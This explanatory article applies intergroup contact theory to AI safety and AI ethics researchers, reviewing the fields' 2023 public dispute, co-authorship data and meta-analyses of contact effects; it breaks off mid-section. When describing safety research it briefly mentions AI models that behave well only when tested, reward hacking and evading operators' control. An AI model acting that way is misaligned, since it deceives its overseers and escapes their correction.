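# Intergroup contact theory and research teams that mix AI safety and AI ethics

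## The two research communities and the contact hypothesis

Intergroup contact theory, from social psychology, explains when meeting members of another group reduces hostility towards that group. The American psychologist Gordon Allport published its best-known version in 1954. Psychologists first used the theory to study racial segregation in the United States and later applied it to other divides, including those between religious groups and between supporters of opposing political parties.

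AI safety researchers and AI ethics researchers both study the harms of artificial intelligence. They have quarrelled in public, and most publish without engaging with the other group's work. A few conferences now bring them together, and any employer that hires both has to decide whether to put them in one team or two. Contact theory predicts how each choice would affect relations between the two groups. Nobody appears to have tested these predictions on them, so most are extrapolated from research on other groups in conflict.

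### Two fields

AI safety researchers work on preventing severe or large-scale harm from AI systems, including loss of control over them. They might study whether a model that follows instructions during testing still follows them when nobody is checking. AI ethics researchers work on fairness, accountability, transparency and the social harms of AI systems, mostly those already in use. They might study why a hiring program rejects more women than men with the same record, and how a rejected applicant could contest the decision.

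Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, say that both fields formed in the mid-2010s, when organisations began using AI systems in practice. Safety research grew out of the work of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could escape human control and possibly cause human extinction. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, say that the field moved from philosophy to engineering with a 2016 research agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. It listed five technical problems, including reward hacking (a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend) and scalable oversight (supervising a system whose work people cannot fully check). Effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good with the resources available, strongly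 shaped safety research. Ethics research came out of critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology, and it grew quickly once systems in use began to cause harms that people could document.

The two communities also differ in their daily work. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the vocabulary of the two literatures. Only ethics papers discussed injustice, facial recognition or the lack of recourse against an automated decision, and only they used participatory methods, in which the people a system affects help to assess or design it. Catastrophic risk and backdoor attacks came up only in safety papers, which also contained nearly all the work on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a model's internal parts compute.

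Ethics researchers have two dedicated conferences, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). Safety researchers have no dedicated peer-reviewed conference. They publish at general machine-learning conferences, in preprints and on blogs, and they argue on web forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. A researcher can build a career in either field and rarely meet people from the other in person.

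The boundary between AI safety and AI ethics is still blurry. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers from across the area and sorted them into technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative groups, because some disciplines fit neither "safety" nor "ethics". Technical researchers reported less collaboration across disciplines than the other groups did. This is only indirect evidence about the divide between safety and ethics, since many technical researchers work on fairness.

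### The quarrel of 2023

Newspapers began covering the tension between the fields, by then several years old, after the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). This open letter, dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks, lists 31,810 signatures. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" in support of its warning. That 2021 paper, by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors, had become a standard ethics critique of large language models.

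The paper's authors did not welcome the citation. In a statement that the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023) published on 31 March, they endorsed a few of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but dismissed its main theme as fearmongering and hype. They called longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today, a dangerous ideology. They wanted regulators to address harms that were already happening, including the exploitation of workers, the appropriation of data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. Margaret Mitchell, one of the authors, told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Roytburg and Miller list broad support for the 2023 moratorium as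 something the two communities share, which is hard to reconcile with this reply.

Two months later, more than 350 researchers, executives and others signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Ethics researchers had been saying that talk of extinction served the AI companies, and the signers included the chief executives of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

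*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) gives the fullest list of each side's complaints. Ethics researchers complained that safety researchers presented speculation as established risk, that a narrow set of people from elite universities was setting priorities for everyone, and that money and attention were shifting away from people already being harmed. Safety researchers complained that ethics researchers dismissed loss of control without an argument, resorted to insults, and treated anyone worried about catastrophe as the follower of a corrupt ideology. The subject was so sensitive that the three withheld some of their references and thanked none of their advisers by name.

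Some of those grievances concern evidence and budgets, while others concern character and come closer to animosity, meaning dislike or distrust of people because of their group. Bristow and colleagues stress that each camp's description of the other is a stereotype, and that many real positions fit neither. They also observe that the two communities have in many cases had no substantial interaction, which they think makes animosity more likely. Contact theorists start from a similar suspicion about isolation between groups.

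### How separate the fields are

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the isolation. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, filtered them with lists of safety and ethics keywords and then with a language model, and kept 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. Each paper's score was the fraction of its matched keywords that were safety keywords, and each author's score pooled the scores of their papers. They then built a network of everyone with more than one paper, with a tie between any two people who had written a paper together. In that network, 83.1% of ties joined two people in the same field.

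The figure is weaker than it looks because the labels come from the same papers that create the ties, which can hide mixed teams. Suppose a safety researcher and an ethics researcher write two papers together and publish nothing else in those years. Their scores are identical, so their tie can never count as a tie between fields, even though theirs is one of the closest cross-field partnerships in the data. Less extreme cases are also affected, because every joint paper pulls its authors' scores towards each other. Roytburg and Miller checked their result against chance by shuffling the labels across the finished network and by rewiring the ties at random. Both procedures break the link between labels and shared papers, so neither can separate a real preference for one's own field from the effect of the labelling rule. Labels based on information outside the joint papers, such as a person's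 training or earlier work, would be better.

Of the 4,564 authors with two or more papers, 27.0% had matched only safety keywords, 22.0% only ethics keywords, and 51.0% a mixture of the two. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaboration between researchers exclusively focused on one field or the other, but under their own rule it cannot be. If a purely safety author and a purely ethics author shared a paper, at least one of them would become a mixed author, so a network of pure authors alone would have no cross-field ties. The separate figures for each field (73.5% for ties that involve a safety researcher, 68.2% for ties that involve an ethics researcher) agree with the overall figure only if every author in the count has one of two labels, so Roytburg and Miller must have assigned the mixed authors to one field or the other.

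Still, the 51% figure overstates how much exchange there is between the fields. One incidental keyword is enough to classify an author as mixed, and the safety list included general words such as "testing" and "validation", which appear in papers on almost any topic. Only 9.5% of papers matched keywords from both lists.

Roytburg and Miller's other main measure is distance. Two co-authors are one step apart, and a co-author's co-author is two steps away. Within five steps, 16.9% of all pairs of one safety author and one ethics author are connected, below the 21.5% expected if the labels were assigned at random. Pairs of safety authors are connected more often (23.6%) and pairs of ethics authors less often (15.0%), so a typical ethics researcher is a little closer to a random safety researcher than to a random colleague in ethics. Within seven steps, 33.8% of cross-field pairs are connected,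 which is statistically indistinguishable from the within-field average of 34.8%.

Much the same is true of the dependence on a few go-betweens. The best-connected 1% of authors sit on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields, but they still sit on 52.9% when the labels are shuffled, because a small prolific core holds this network together however one divides it. The data support a moderate separation in co-authorship, though its size is uncertain, and they don't measure how researchers feel.

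### Hostility or neglect

What researchers write about the other field is a closer measure of their attitudes. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers up to July 2025. Of these, 1,775 came from every year of FAccT and AIES, and 1,780 were safety papers from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement (how directly it addresses the other field's positions) and on integration (how far it combines both fields' concerns in one framework). A score of 3 or 4 counted as high. The two scores give four modes of engagement, shown here for the 3,536 papers whose full text was available.

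| Mode | Description | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | An attempt to discredit the other field | High | Low | 32 |
| Critical bridging | Open treatment of disagreements together with a search for joint work | High | High | 59 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Concerns of both fields side by side, with little discussion of the other field's positions | Low | High | 72 |
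| Disengagement | Work on one field's agenda alone | Low | Low | 3,373 |

Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of the papers. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never mention the other field. Fewer than 1% of the papers are confrontational, and 26 of those 32 are ethics papers.

The model's sorting of the papers is rough. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, and their agreement with the model, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was initially 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they found those reasons persuasive, so the higher figures partly reflect the model's influence on them. Only 100 of the papers they checked came from the disengaged group. Still, even if there were several times as many confrontational papers as the model counted,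 they would be a very small share of the literature.

The term "disengagement" poses a harder problem. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to take up the tensions between the fields, but they apply it to any paper that doesn't discuss those tensions. A paper on the internal circuits of a language model has no particular reason to discuss hiring discrimination, yet they count it together with a paper whose author ignores ethics research out of contempt. "Confrontation" is also too broad. One of their examples is the argument that worries about loss of control presume abilities that deployed systems often lack, which a person can believe without disliking safety researchers.

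Conference papers don't show how rude researchers are to each other, because reviewers and editors take the insults out. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) locates the dispute on Twitter/X, at conferences, in preprints, in public wagers and in the press. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their collection may miss what happens on social media and the safety forums. Their counts are good evidence that researchers in the two fields seldom take notice of each other in print, but poor evidence about animosity, which could be rare, or common and kept out of journals.

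If most researchers have no strong feelings about the other field, contact has little dislike to reduce, and its benefit would have to come from people learning what the others know. Contact could also create friction where there was none. If a vocal minority holds most of the dislike, its members are probably the least likely to volunteer for a mixed team. The published record fits widespread neglect and a loud quarrel among a few researchers better than it fits general hostility between the fields, but no survey has measured how researchers in each field feel about the other.

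### Allport's hypothesis

Social scientists of the 1930s and 1940s disagreed about what would happen if Black and white Americans mixed. In *Intergroup Contact Theory*, Müller, Ninković and colleagues quote one writer who expected suspicion, resentment and open conflict, and another who believed that isolation let prejudice grow like a disease. Evidence came from the merchant marine, which began desegregating its crews in the 1940s. Norman Brophy interviewed white sailors and scored their prejudice. Their education and birthplace made little difference. Prejudice was highest among those who had never sailed with a Black crewmate and lowest among those who had done so on four or more voyages, though less prejudiced men may have been more willing to join mixed crews.

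Allport drew this kind of work together in *The Nature of Prejudice*. His hypothesis was that personal contact between members of different groups can be among the most effective ways to reduce prejudice, provided the circumstances are right. He named four conditions:

- Equal status: neither group ranks above the other within the situation. Two nurses of different religions on the same grade and the same ward have it; a householder and her cleaner do not.
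- Common goals: both groups want the same outcome. Neighbours from two communities who both want a pedestrian crossing outside the school share a goal.
- Cooperation: members of the two groups have to work together to get there, without competing. Two cooks on one dinner service depend on each other, whereas two sales staff may want the shop to do well and still fight over commission.
- Support of authorities: people with standing, or the law or local custom, back the contact. A head teacher who seats children from two estates together, and tells the parents why, supplies this.

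Allport thought that under these conditions people would come to see one another as individuals and teammates. They would know more about the other group, feel less anxious around its members and sympathise with them more readily. He warned that contact in bad conditions could backfire. Later studies have found that contact usually lowers prejudice somewhat, even where some of the conditions are missing.

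### Three ways of bringing the fields together

In contact theory, contact means actual interaction, so merely using the same lift does not count. The arrangements available to safety and ethics researchers differ mainly in how much interaction they require.

In a mixed team, safety and ethics researchers work on the same project and are jointly responsible for the result. For example, they might write a joint report on a new model before its release, covering both discriminatory output and the chance that the model evades its operators' control. This shared responsibility gives them a common goal and makes them depend on each other to some extent, but it does not give them equal status or guarantee that anyone senior cares whether the collaboration works.

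Adjacent teams are separate safety and ethics teams in one organisation or on one floor. Bristow and colleagues recommend something close to this, with different teams or departments responsible for different concerns, to settle disputes over priorities. It may well do so, but a clean division of labour also removes the main reason for the two teams to talk. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classify this kind of bargain, in which one side takes fairness and the other takes alignment, as compartmentalised coexistence.

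A shared venue is a conference, workshop or programme that both groups attend. The clearest example is the annual conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). Bo and colleagues recruited most of their participants through its 2026 meeting because, unlike FAccT and AIES, it draws many technical safety researchers. Roytburg and Miller admire the association's purpose but point out that its call for papers still tends to put safety and ethics topics in separate tracks. A participant could therefore attend for days and talk only to people from her own field.

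### Where the analogy with ethnic prejudice strains

Allport had in mind groups that people are mostly born into, whereas people choose to work in AI safety, often because they already hold certain views, and they can leave the field. They can usually also choose whether to join a mixed team. Those who join are likely to be friendlier to begin with, so good relations inside the team would show little about the effect of contact.

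Membership in either field is also professional, and it determines which methods count as serious, which conferences advance a career and who provides grants. The two fields are not simply a majority and a minority, as in the desegregation studies, and a researcher who dislikes the other field may be thinking mostly about money. Ethics researchers, according to Bristow and colleagues, hold that concern with extinction diverts funds from present harms, while some safety researchers dispute that any such imbalance exists. But this professional dispute might be easier to resolve because it lacks the history of violence and legal exclusion that affected the sailors in Brophy's study.

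The largest difference is that beliefs partly define the groups. Bristow and colleagues think one of the root disagreements is how likely people are to lose control of advanced AI. Safety researchers generally expect this to become possible if the technology keeps developing, while ethics researchers generally regard the chance as negligible for the foreseeable future. A white sailor who found his Black crewmates dependable learned that one of his beliefs about them was false. An ethics researcher who gets to know a safety colleague may learn that he really does take human extinction seriously and would move money towards preventing it. Getting to know him would then confirm what she already thought about his views, and she would need some other reason to like or trust him.

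## How much contact changes attitudes

On average, contact slightly improves attitudes towards the other group. Estimates of the improvement have shrunk since 2006, as researchers moved from surveys to randomised experiments and then to experiments with outcomes they had chosen in advance. An employer choosing between a mixed team and adjacent teams needs to know the likely size of the benefit. The size also determines whether anyone could test contact theory on safety and ethics researchers, because detecting a small effect takes a very large experiment.

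### What an effect size means

Researchers measure prejudice on many different scales. To compare studies, they convert each result into an effect size:

effect size = (average with contact − average without contact) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely scores spread around the average. Suppose safety researchers rate their warmth towards ethics researchers from 0 to 100, and their ratings have an SD of 20 points. A joint project that raised the average from 50 to 58 would have an effect of 8 ÷ 20 = 0.4 SD. An effect of 0.08 SD would be a rise of 1.6 points.

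If ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.39 SD gives a randomly chosen person who had contact a 61% chance of being warmer than a randomly chosen person who did not. With an effect of 0.08 SD, the chance is 52%, and with no effect it would be 50%.

### Four estimates

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one average. *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006) covers 515 studies of contact from the 1940s to 2000, most of them observational. In 2019, Paluck, Green and Green combined 27 randomised experiments. *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (Lowe, 2025) reviews both results and adds a new meta-analysis limited to pre-registered experiments, whose researchers publicly posted the basic design and main outcomes beforehand. The newest estimate comes from *Reducing Prejudice* (Clochard, 2026), which includes experiments with and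 without pre-registration.

| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Average effect, all studies (SD) | Average effect, studies with advance plans (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pettigrew and Tropp | 515 studies, mostly observational | 0.43 | – |
| Paluck, Green and Green | 27 randomised experiments | 0.39 | 0.02 (three studies) |
| Lowe | 41 pre-registered experiments | – | 0.08 for contact alone, 0.13 for contact within a wider programme |
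| Clochard | 61 papers on randomised, in-person contact | 0.29 | 0.15 |

### Surveys and self-selection

Pettigrew and Tropp found an average correlation of about −0.21 between contact and prejudice, meaning that people with more contact tended to be less prejudiced. A standard formula for converting a correlation r into an effect size, 2r ÷ √(1 − r²), gives 0.43, ignoring the minus sign. The formula treats the data as a comparison of two equal groups, one with contact and one without, but most of the data did not have that form. Of the 696 samples in the main analysis, 492 came from surveys and field studies and only 36 from true experiments, so 0.43 standard deviations is a poor forecast of what a new programme would achieve.

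As with Brophy's sailors, more tolerant people may have sought out more contact. Pettigrew and Tropp checked for this by comparing studies according to how much choice participants had. Self-selection should make the correlation stronger where people could choose, but it was strongest where they had no choice (−0.28, against −0.22 with full choice). But the studies without choice also used better methods, and once Pettigrew and Tropp controlled for study quality, choice made no difference. Their check is evidence against self-selection as the whole explanation, but it cannot show how much of the 0.43 would remain without it.

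Pettigrew and Tropp also looked for publication bias, the tendency to publish striking results and leave weak ones unpublished. Most of their tests suggested it was not a serious problem. It would have taken more than 1,200 missing samples with no effect to make the overall result statistically insignificant, and the 119 unpublished samples they found had slightly larger effects than the published ones. But under a model that assumes small studies with weak results are missing, the overall correlation fell to −0.02, indistinguishable from zero. Among the 118 samples that compared separate groups and had strong controls, the correlation under the same model was about −0.11, or 0.22 SD by the formula above. They regarded this test as an exception that called for some caution, but given what later researchers found, it may have been the most accurate one they ran.

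### Small experiments and missing results

Random assignment removes self-selection because chance decides who has contact. Yet the 27 randomised experiments that Paluck, Green and Green combined gave an average effect of 0.39 SD, nearly the same as the older studies. Almost half of the experiments used college students, and 70% took place in the United States. Lowe points to two warning signs in these data: the less precise experiments had larger effects, and the average fell to 0.016 SD in the three with a pre-analysis plan, a detailed description of the analysis that researchers register before they begin.

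When only significant results are published, small published experiments are more likely than large ones to exaggerate an effect. With 50 people in each arm, the standard error (the typical distance between an experiment's estimate and the truth) is about 0.2 SD, so a result must be at least 1.96 × 0.2 = 0.39 SD from zero to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.08 SD, about 6% of such experiments would reach that threshold in the positive direction by chance, and each would show an effect at least 4.9 times the true one. A meta-analyst who could find only those experiments would greatly overestimate how much contact changes attitudes.

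Researchers can exaggerate an effect within a single experiment too. If they measure ten outcomes and write mainly about the two that improved, the evidence for contact looks stronger than it is. Planning the analysis in advance makes this harder to do. Three experiments are far too few to conclude that the true average effect is zero, but they gave Lowe a reason to collect more of the same kind.

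### The pre-registered experiments

Lowe searched three public registries for experiments registered by the end of 2023. Of 2,483 entries, 53 met his criteria, and he found results for 41, with 39,623 participants in 23 countries. He counted only outcomes the researchers had named in advance as primary. The other 12 may be unfinished, but if researchers shelved some of them because the results were disappointing, his averages are still a little too high.

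He separated two comparisons that earlier reviews had mixed. In 25 experiments, the groups being compared differed only in how much contact they had with the other group. For example, researchers put some football players in religiously mixed teams and others in teams from one religion. The average effect in these experiments was 0.08 SD. In 22 experiments, some of which were also among the 25, researchers compared people in a programme that included contact with people who got nothing, and the average effect was 0.13 SD. The choice between a mixed team and adjacent teams resembles the first comparison, since everyone has colleagues either way. The choice between a new joint workshop and no workshop is closer to the second.

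Lowe's statistical model has two levels. Let e be the effect that experiment k estimated and s its standard error. Let t be the true effect in that particular setting, m the average true effect across settings, and v the standard deviation of the true effects. Then:

- e is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean t and standard deviation s.
- t is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation v.

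The first level describes chance error within an experiment, and the second allows the effect of contact to vary by place. Lowe estimated m at 0.08 and v at about 0.1.

If a small trial of mixed teams produced an estimate of 0.50 SD with a standard error of 0.2, the model would give that result a weight of v² ÷ (v² + s²) = 0.01 ÷ 0.05 = 0.2 and the general average of 0.08 SD the remaining 0.8. The best guess for the true effect would then be 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.08, or about 0.16 SD, so one encouraging pilot in one laboratory should change a manager's expectations only a little.

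Under the same model, half of the effects in new settings should fall between roughly 0 and 0.15 SD, and 95% between −0.2 and 0.35 SD. About a quarter of future contact interventions would therefore make attitudes worse on average, though many of those negative effects would be tiny. The forecast is for each intervention's average effect, so it doesn't show what share of participants would become more hostile. It also assumes that the new setting resembles the old ones, which nobody has checked for AI researchers.

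A programme can improve one outcome and worsen another. Lowe describes an experiment in which Mousa and colleagues put Lebanese and Syrian adolescents in mixed or separate classes for 12 weeks. Two weeks afterwards, those in mixed classes held less prejudiced attitudes, but they were five percentage points less likely to attend an event about the other group's culture. Mousa and colleagues suggest that these adolescents had already had as much contact with the other group as they wanted.

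### Good conditions and long contact

Poor conditions don't explain the small average. Fourteen of Lowe's in-person experiments met all four of Allport's conditions, and their average effect was, if anything, slightly smaller. Restricting the analysis to contact of at least four hours did not produce a larger average either. In-person experiments that met both criteria averaged about 0.05 SD.

Some of these experiments involved intensive contact. Researchers in Hungary randomly assigned classroom seats to more than two thousand state-school pupils, who spent several hundred hours beside their deskmates. The researchers detected no effect on discrimination or friendships between ethnic groups. In Norway, army recruits shared rooms for eight weeks of boot camp, with equal rank, common tasks and officers who enforced cooperation. Sharing with ethnic-minority recruits improved soldiers' opinion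 of immigrants' work ethic, but not their view of whether immigrants made Norway a better place to live.

A well-run mixed team could therefore meet every condition and barely change what its members think of the other field. The conditions may still be worth having. Lowe notes that when experimenters varied one condition, contact generally worked better with it than without it. He concludes that the conditions help but are not enough to produce large effects.

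### Why Clochard's average is higher

Clochard searched Google Scholar and Web of Science and followed citations, so he was more likely to find experiments that someone had already written up. He also included experiments without pre-registration and counted all the main outcomes in each paper, 209 in total. His average effect was 0.292 SD (95% confidence interval 0.214 to 0.371).

Clochard found the same warning signs as earlier reviewers. Less precise experiments had larger effects, and unusually many results were barely statistically significant. He tried two corrections. The first fits a line relating effects to precision and extends it to an infinitely large study, which lowered the average effect to 0.237. The second discards every significantly positive result as suspect and reconstructs the full distribution from the rest, which gave a deliberately conservative estimate of 0.17, with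 a wide interval from 0.076 to 0.43. The registered experiments alone averaged 0.152.

The gap between Clochard's 0.15 and Lowe's 0.08 is smaller than it looks. Clochard pooled contact on its own with contact inside wider programmes, so his figure should be compared with Lowe's 0.13 as well as Lowe's 0.08. The remaining difference probably comes partly from the choice of outcomes. When Lowe applied his own rules to 13 experiments that also appeared in an earlier version of Clochard's analysis, he got 0.04 SD where Clochard had 0.12. Online contact cannot explain the gap, because Clochard excluded it and Lowe, who included it, found larger effects there.

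Clochard stresses that backlash is rare, since only 8 of his 209 results were significantly negative. This is compatible with Lowe's forecast, because few experiments are large enough to distinguish an effect of −0.05 SD from zero. Most mildly harmful programmes would therefore appear to have no effect.

The best starting guess is that working in a mixed team improves attitudes by about 0.1 SD more than working in adjacent teams, with a real possibility of no benefit. That guess may be too high if most safety and ethics researchers are indifferent to each other. Clochard criticizes experimenters for rarely measuring how prejudiced their participants were before contact. For example, they ask white participants whether Black people can be trusted but never ask the same question about white people. Without that baseline, researchers can't tell how the effect of contact depends on participants'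 initial hostility.

### Allport's conditions compared across studies

Pettigrew and Tropp also compared studies that met a condition with studies that didn't. The average correlation was stronger in 134 samples from programmes designed to create good conditions (−0.287) than in the other samples (−0.204). The difference shrank but remained when they allowed for research quality. Within the 134 samples, equal status, common goals and cooperation made no significant difference, though the three tended to occur together, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate. Programmes with only the support of authorities did as well as those with two or more conditions. But all these programmes had that support, so its effect cannot be separated from the effects of whatever else a planned programme provides.

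Clochard compared three sets of ratings of how fully each experiment met the conditions, on a scale from 0 to 100. The first came from online participants, who read descriptions of the experiments and won a bonus for correctly guessing other participants' average rating. The second was Clochard's own, and the third came from ChatGPT. He treated common goals and cooperation as one condition and added two that later researchers had proposed, a positive encounter and the potential for friendship.

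The table shows how much the effect size (in SD) differs when one rating is 10 points higher and the others are held constant. An asterisk marks a difference that is statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Condition | Online participants | Clochard | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common goals | −0.10* | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Equal status | −0.10 | −0.04 | −0.06 |
| Support of authorities | +0.04 | +0.11* | +0.01 |
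| Positive encounter | +0.15* | +0.09 | +0.03 |
| Potential for friendship | −0.01 | −0.07 | +0.06 |

Clochard writes in his introduction that stronger support from authorities goes with larger effects. This holds only for his own ratings, which he made knowing the experiments' results, and he acknowledges the risk of bias. The negative link with common goals appears only in the online participants' ratings. No condition is significantly linked to effect size in all three columns.

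Clochard rightly calls these correlations descriptive, because nobody randomly assigned the conditions to the studies. Suppose shared goals always add 0.1 SD to the effect of contact. Organisers run football leagues, which have shared goals, in towns recovering from war, where contact would otherwise have no effect. Psychologists run discussion groups without shared goals at peaceful universities, where contact has an effect of 0.3 SD. A meta-analyst comparing the leagues' 0.1 SD with the discussion groups' 0.3 SD would find that shared goals go with weaker effects, even though they always help.

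An experimenter who varies one condition avoids this problem, because the participants, the setting and the questionnaire are the same in both arms. Lowe varied common goals in an Indian cricket league and found that they made contact more effective, the opposite of Clochard's correlation. Such an experiment covers only one place, but it is better evidence about the condition it varies than a correlation across 61 papers. Clochard also notes that the experiments in his collection scored between 43 and 86 out of 100 on common goals. They include hardly any openly competitive contact, so they cannot be used to measure how much damage competition does.

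### How large a test would have to be

Suppose someone wanted to assign safety and ethics researchers at random to mixed or separate teams and then measure their attitudes. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. For two equal arms, the number of people needed in each is approximately:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² = 15.68 ÷ d²

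Here d is the effect size, 1.96 is the threshold for significance, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With the 0.39 SD effect from Paluck, Green and Green, each arm needs about 103 people. With Lowe's 0.08 SD effect, each arm needs 2,450 people, or 4,900 across both arms, because detecting an effect one fifth as large takes roughly 25 times as many people.

That is more than the 4,564 authors with two or more papers in the data that Roytburg and Miller collected on both fields. All 20,690 authors in the data would be enough, but the rest had only one relevant paper each. Many also may not be safety researchers in the sense used here. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classifies 4,317 of the same papers again. Its labels match Roytburg and Miller's for 81% of their ethics papers but only 27% of their safety papers. Most of the safety papers whose labels differ concern reliability,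 such as a model's robustness to unusual inputs, or general machine learning.

The number of participants needed also depends on the trial's design. Teammates influence one another, so six people in one team provide less information than six unconnected people. If the correlation between teammates' attitudes were 0.1, the trial would need half again as many people, or about 7,350. Measuring attitudes both before and after would reduce the original 4,900 to about 2,500 if the correlation between the two measurements were 0.7.

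Bo and colleagues' survey had 93 respondents. An experiment with that many participants could reliably detect only effects of about 0.58 SD or larger, so contact might still have its usual small effect even if the experiment found no significant improvement. If it did find a significant improvement, its estimate of the effect would probably be much too high.

### The nearest comparisons

None of Lowe's 41 experiments brought together two professions that share a workplace. Interprofessional education, in which students of medicine, nursing and social work train together, would be a closer match, because these students chose their professions, as safety and ethics researchers did. Neither Lowe nor Clochard estimates its effect separately. Even a good result would have to be applied to research teams with caution, because students are still forming their professional loyalties, whereas established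 safety and ethics researchers have reputations and grants tied to their fields.

Lowe describes an experiment by Grady and colleagues in Nigeria with two groups divided by occupation, farmers and pastoralists, who were in conflict. In ten communities, committees drawn from both groups decided how to spend $27,000 on projects such as boreholes, while mediators worked with local leaders and people discussed the causes of the conflict in public forums. After 18 months, attitudes and physical security were better there than in five communities without the programme. The committees gave rivals a joint budget, as research funding could, but the programme combined contact with money and mediation, so the improvement cannot be credited to contact alone.

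Supporters of opposing political parties resemble safety and ethics researchers in another way, since beliefs partly define their groups. Six of Lowe's seven online experiments paired people across party lines, and effects in the seven were about 0.25 SD larger than in the in-person experiments. In one of these cross-party experiments, Americans who chatted about the 2020 election with a supporter of the other party felt 0.36 SD less animosity towards that party three days later than people who had written an essay about the election by themselves.

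These results suggest that contact can soften feelings between groups who disagree about important questions, but they don't show why the effects were so large. Judging by Lowe's figures, all of his experiments on party supporters took place online, so he cannot separate the effect of the type of group from the effect of meeting online. People may feel less anxious in a text chat, or they may guess what the experimenter hopes to find and answer accordingly. The chats also involved strangers, who did not have to share an office or compete for a grant afterwards. A similar experiment with safety and ethics researchers would be feasible, because about 240 participants would be enough to detect the effect if it were again 0.36 SD.

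## From a shared workplace to working together

In most experiments on contact, researchers arranged for people to meet. An employer who seats safety and ethics researchers on the same floor only makes it easy for them to meet, and they may still not meet. Studies of scientists suggest that working near each other leads to new collaborations, though slowly and only for a small minority of those who become neighbours.

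### Why distance matters

*Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (Catalini, 2018) distinguishes two costs of working with someone. Search costs are the time and effort it takes to find a suitable partner. Execution costs are the time and effort the partners then spend meeting, coordinating and explaining complicated results to each other. A shared corridor lowers both. An ethics researcher auditing a chatbot might hear over coffee that a safety colleague has built a tool for testing it, a tool she would never have looked for in the safety literature. If they then work together, she can walk over to his desk for help when the tool crashes.

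Thomas Allen reported in 1977 that engineers talked about their work far less often when their desks were farther apart. But managers tend to seat people together when those people already have reasons to talk, so this finding doesn't prove that moving desks would change how often people talk. To test that, a researcher needs cases where desks moved for reasons unrelated to who needed to talk to whom.

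### The asbestos removal at Jussieu

Catalini found such a case at the Jussieu science campus in Paris. France banned asbestos in public buildings after a 1996 report on cancer, and between 1997 and 2014 a separate body cleared the campus in five waves. The body moved laboratories at short notice and gave them little say in where they went. Catalini used 39,527 publications from 1980 to 2010 to see which laboratories wrote papers together. He counted two laboratories as neighbours if they were in the same tower or connecting building. The moves made 383 pairs of laboratories neighbours and separated 248 pairs.

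He compared each pair's collaboration before and after the move, adjusting for changes that affected the whole campus. In an average year, only 0.4% of pairs wrote a paper together. Becoming neighbours raised a pair's chance of doing so by about 1.5 percentage points, an increase of roughly 3.5 times the average rate. Pairs had not begun to collaborate more before they became neighbours, which suggests that laboratories had not arranged to move next to their preferred partners.

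A pair that started from the campus average would have had only about a 1.9% chance of a joint paper in any year after the move. The move had no visible effect for the first two years, so an employer who judged a new seating plan after twelve months would probably conclude that it had failed. But joint papers are a demanding measure. Members of laboratories that never published together may still have talked often, and neighbours gradually cited more of the same literature, even in papers they wrote separately.

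Being close to one group can also reduce collaboration with others. During the relocations, laboratories did a larger share of their on-campus collaboration with neighbours (up 1.6 percentage points) and a smaller share with laboratories elsewhere on campus (down 3.7 points). Overall, they worked more among their own members. Catalini suggests that the moves gave them worse neighbours than they would have chosen.

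Separation did not significantly reduce collaboration. Catalini infers that distance hinders finding collaborators more than working with them, so people who have already found each other can keep working together from further away. Clancy, in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, draws on this study to argue that physical proximity matters most when a working relationship begins. A hybrid team might therefore bring its members together for the first few months and let them work from home afterwards. But the Jussieu result only weakly supports that plan, because the estimate is imprecise and the laboratories with recorded locations were never more than about 450 metres apart, close enough for separated colleagues to keep meeting in person.

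### Ninety minutes in the same room

*A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, by Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, describes a randomised experiment at Harvard Medical School that tested a much briefer form of closeness. The researchers worked with the organisers of a grant competition for new uses of medical imaging. Each award was worth $50,000, and every application needed at least two investigators. Applicants had to attend one of three evening events in early 2012.

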